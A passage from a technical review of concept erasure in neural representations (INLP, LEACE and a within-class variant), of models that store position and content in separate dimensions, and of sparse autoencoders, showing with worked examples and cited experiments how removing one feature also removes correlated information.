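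$$\frac{\big((1,0)\cdot(0.6,1)\big)^2}{1.36} = \frac{0.36}{1.36} \approx 26\%.$$

If $c$ and $s$ agreed in only half of the texts, the punctuation direction would be $(0, 1)$, and projecting it out would remove none of the concept.

Besides the 26% loss, the projection also doesn't fully remove punctuation. Each text is left with a single number proportional to $c - 0.6s$.

| Text | Share of texts | $c - 0.6s$ |
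|---|---|---|
| Request with a question mark | 40% | 0.4 |
| Request without one | 10% | 1.6 |
| Other text with a question mark | 10% | −1.6 |
| Other text without one | 40% | −0.4 |

The average is 0 both with and without a question mark, so the projection meets the condition in the theorem. But among requests, this number still determines the punctuation exactly. Across all texts, a nonlinear classifier can recover the punctuation because the four values are different. On new data where $c$ and $s$ agree half the time, the averages are −0.6 with a question mark and 0.6 without, so even a linear classifier could detect it. LEACE has the same problem here because it turns each vector into $(c - 0.6s,\ 0)$, which contains the same information.

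INLP does worse. A classifier trained to convergence uses only $s$, so the first round removes punctuation and leaves $c$ intact. But $c$ predicts punctuation with 80% accuracy, so the second round removes $c$ too, and nothing remains.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a maximum-margin probe can use features that accompany a property, even if the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the accompanying features also separate the examples closest to the boundary. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes the two kinds of information, and further rounds of projection can shrink the vectors to zero.

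The experiments used three real tasks and an artificial one. In one of the real tasks, judging whether two sentences contradict each other, the unwanted property was the presence of negation words. The more closely the unwanted property was correlated with the right answer, the more useful information INLP removed, until the main classifier did no better than chance. Even a classifier that had not used the property either began to use it after INLP or became less accurate.

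This weakens the conclusions from amnesic probing. Some of the damage that Elazar and colleagues attributed to removing part-of-speech information could have come from removing other information correlated with it. Their control, which removed random directions, doesn't account for this.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to LEACE. It doesn't train a probe, so a probe's mistakes can't affect it, and it removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with LEACE, the damage was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. With INLP it had been greatest at layer 6, so much of the earlier effect in the middle layers probably came from removing other information as well.

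But LEACE removes the whole difference between the class averages, including anything correlated with the property. Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several decoder-only models and measured how many bits the models needed to predict each byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the number rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions had no effect. For Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 needed when guessing tokens from their frequency alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use the topic of the text, so the erasure probably removed other information too.

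### Erasing within each class

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a better linear eraser can't avoid this conflict. If a concept and an unwanted feature are correlated, no version of the vectors can keep the concept linearly readable while hiding the feature from linear classifiers both overall and within each class. In the example, $c$ itself predicts punctuation, so hiding punctuation overall requires distorting $c$, and that distortion reveals punctuation within each class.

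They therefore stop trying to hide the feature overall. Their version of LEACE measures the feature's effect separately in each class. Texts with and without a question mark differ only along $(0, 1)$, both among requests and among the other texts. Removing this direction leaves $c$ unchanged. One can still guess the punctuation from $c$ with 80% accuracy, but the vector contains no more information about it than the label "request" does.

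This method requires labels for both the concept and the feature, and examples of all four combinations. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a related refinement, training each round's classifier on people from a single profession, because gender can be undetectable in the vectors overall but still detectable among nurses, for example.

He and colleagues tested their method on images, including chest X-rays. The concept was a collapsed lung, and the unwanted feature was a chest tube, which is used to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After ordinary LEACE, classifiers could still detect tubes among images with the same diagnosis. With the new version, linear classifiers regained most of the diagnostic accuracy they had lost under LEACE, and tubes were not much easier to detect among images with the same diagnosis. Text models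 may behave differently, but the proof applies to any vectors.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds to LEACE the condition that the covariance between the vectors and the concept must stay the same. But He and colleagues note that, for a feature with two values, this deletes the same direction as LEACE, so a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after either method.

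Erasure makes more sense when the unwanted feature is large and mostly unrelated to the concept. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), vectors for summaries of Swiss court cases formed two clusters, one German and one French, and LEACE merged them. Across several datasets, LEACE improved results more when a single direction accounted for much of the variance, as language did here. If the German and French summaries cover similar topics, this is close to the balanced case in the example.

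Nonlinear classifiers can still recover a property after LEACE. In a comparison in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), accuracy at recovering a binary property fell only from 88.0% to 84.5% after LEACE. FaRM, a nonlinear method, lowered it to 53.7%, close to chance, and reduced accuracy on the main task from 75.8% to 73.9%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) propose further nonlinear methods. He and colleagues also proved a nonlinear version of their result, so these methods face the same conflict. If vectors contain no information about punctuation overall but still contain some about requests, they must contain information about punctuation within at least one class.

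The usual check after erasure is to train a new linear probe for the feature. This is uninformative on the data used to fit LEACE, because the probe will be at chance there by construction. Instead, He and colleagues used new data, included nonlinear classifiers, and measured how well the classifiers recovered the feature within each class.

### Training a model to keep information apart

A model can also store different kinds of information in different dimensions from the start. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski gave each token of a small BERT-like model 48 dimensions for position and 720 for content. Attention uses both parts to decide which tokens to draw on, but it updates each part separately. Only the small neural network in each layer mixes them. The model predicts hidden words from the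 content dimensions alone, so it does not have to overwrite position to make a prediction.

The separation was incomplete. The table gives the $R^2$ of linear probes that predicted three kinds of position from each part in the fifth of the six layers.

| Information | Position dimensions | Content dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Token's place in the text | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Which sentence the token is in | 0.85 | 0.27 |
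| Token's place within its sentence | 0.06 | 0.73 |

The content dimensions held nearly all the information about a token's place within its sentence. This makes some sense, because a word's place in a sentence is closely related to its grammatical role. Someone who used only the content dimensions to avoid position effects would still have sentence position as a confound.

Mixing the two parts also helped. When the researchers split the small neural network in two as well, the position dimensions no longer learned where sentences and paragraphs begin and end.

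The full model had the best probe score on 42 of 65 linguistic phenomena, including 12 ties, when compared with ordinary versions of the same architecture. It led on 14 of 21 phenomena in syntax and 16 of 24 in meaning, but on only one of four in word structure. Its average scores for syntax and meaning were only slightly higher than those of the best ordinary version, at 0.75 versus 0.73 and 0.46 versus 0.45. Results on standard language tasks were about the same. All the models had six layers, and nobody has shown that the design works in large decoder-only models.

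Grammar and meaning are harder to assign to separate dimensions. In *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Zhang (2026) trained autoencoders, which compress a sentence into vectors and then reconstruct it, to encode syntax in one space and meaning in another. The syntax space comes from a network that reads the sentence's structure as a graph. On mathematical expressions, feeding the syntax and meaning vectors separately into the decoder improved performance, which suggests that they hold complementary information. The vectors could still overlap, though. Words carry clues to grammar, so the meaning space could contain some syntax unless training prevents it.

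### Splitting vectors with sparse autoencoders

The methods so far require someone to name the unwanted feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary of features from a model's vectors, usually without labels, and approximates each vector as follows:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x + a_i).$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is in the vector $x$. The numbers $a_i$ and $b$ are offsets. Training adjusts all the parameters to minimize

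$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the approximation. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, keeps most features at zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a feature is most active and try to work out what it represents.

The penalty can favour features that mix form and meaning. Suppose a request adds $(1, 0)$ to a vector and a question mark adds $(0, 1)$. With one dictionary entry for each, a request with a question mark has a total activity of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single entry that points along $(1, 1)$ reproduces the same vector with an activity of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. If the two often occur together, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by learning one feature for both. Correlation in the data is therefore a problem for this method too.

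Some features track grammar, although the clearest examples come from training with labels. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) learned a dictionary of 64 entries for a small sentence-embedding model. They trained it to reconstruct token vectors and to predict parts of speech and grammatical relations. For one entry, 92% of the words were adjectives modifying a noun, such as "technical" and "cool". Another was associated with subjects in 61% of cases, but its top words were "they", "him", "wife" and "husband", which all refer to people. That entry seems to respond to both grammar and meaning. Because the training rewarded grammatical information, these results don't show how often such features would appear without labels.

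Tehenan and colleagues also show that when a sentence vector is an average of token vectors, the activity of each entry is averaged too. An entry that is very active on one word can then look the same as one that is slightly active on every word, so the sentence vector no longer shows whether a feature belongs to one word or to the whole sentence.

Looking only at the texts that activate a feature most strongly can hide that it responds to several different things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that samples 1,000 highly activating texts for a feature, sorts them into five clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, responded to quantities, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an". The first two are kinds of meaning and the last is mostly form.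 However, this was an ordinary neuron, and sparse autoencoders are designed to separate such mixtures. The method always produces five descriptions, so some of the variety may come from the clustering. On average, a description distinguished matching texts from others with an AUC of only 0.65, compared with 0.54 when the clusters contained random sentences.

Unsupervised features can follow either form or meaning. The slang features that Kialy and colleagues found in three languages can't depend on the spelling of particular words. But when Cowley and colleagues compared "boiling water" with "100 °C" in Gemma-2-2B, the 20 most active features for each had none in common. The texts for the two also differed in length, subject and almost everything else except heat, and less active features could still represent high temperature.

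Scherbakov and colleagues cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders failed to recover a model's true features or did worse than simpler methods. To measure how often single features separate form from meaning, one could run a sparse autoencoder on requests and factual questions, each with and without a question mark. One would then count the features that respond either to the question mark or to the difference between requests and factual questions, but not to both.
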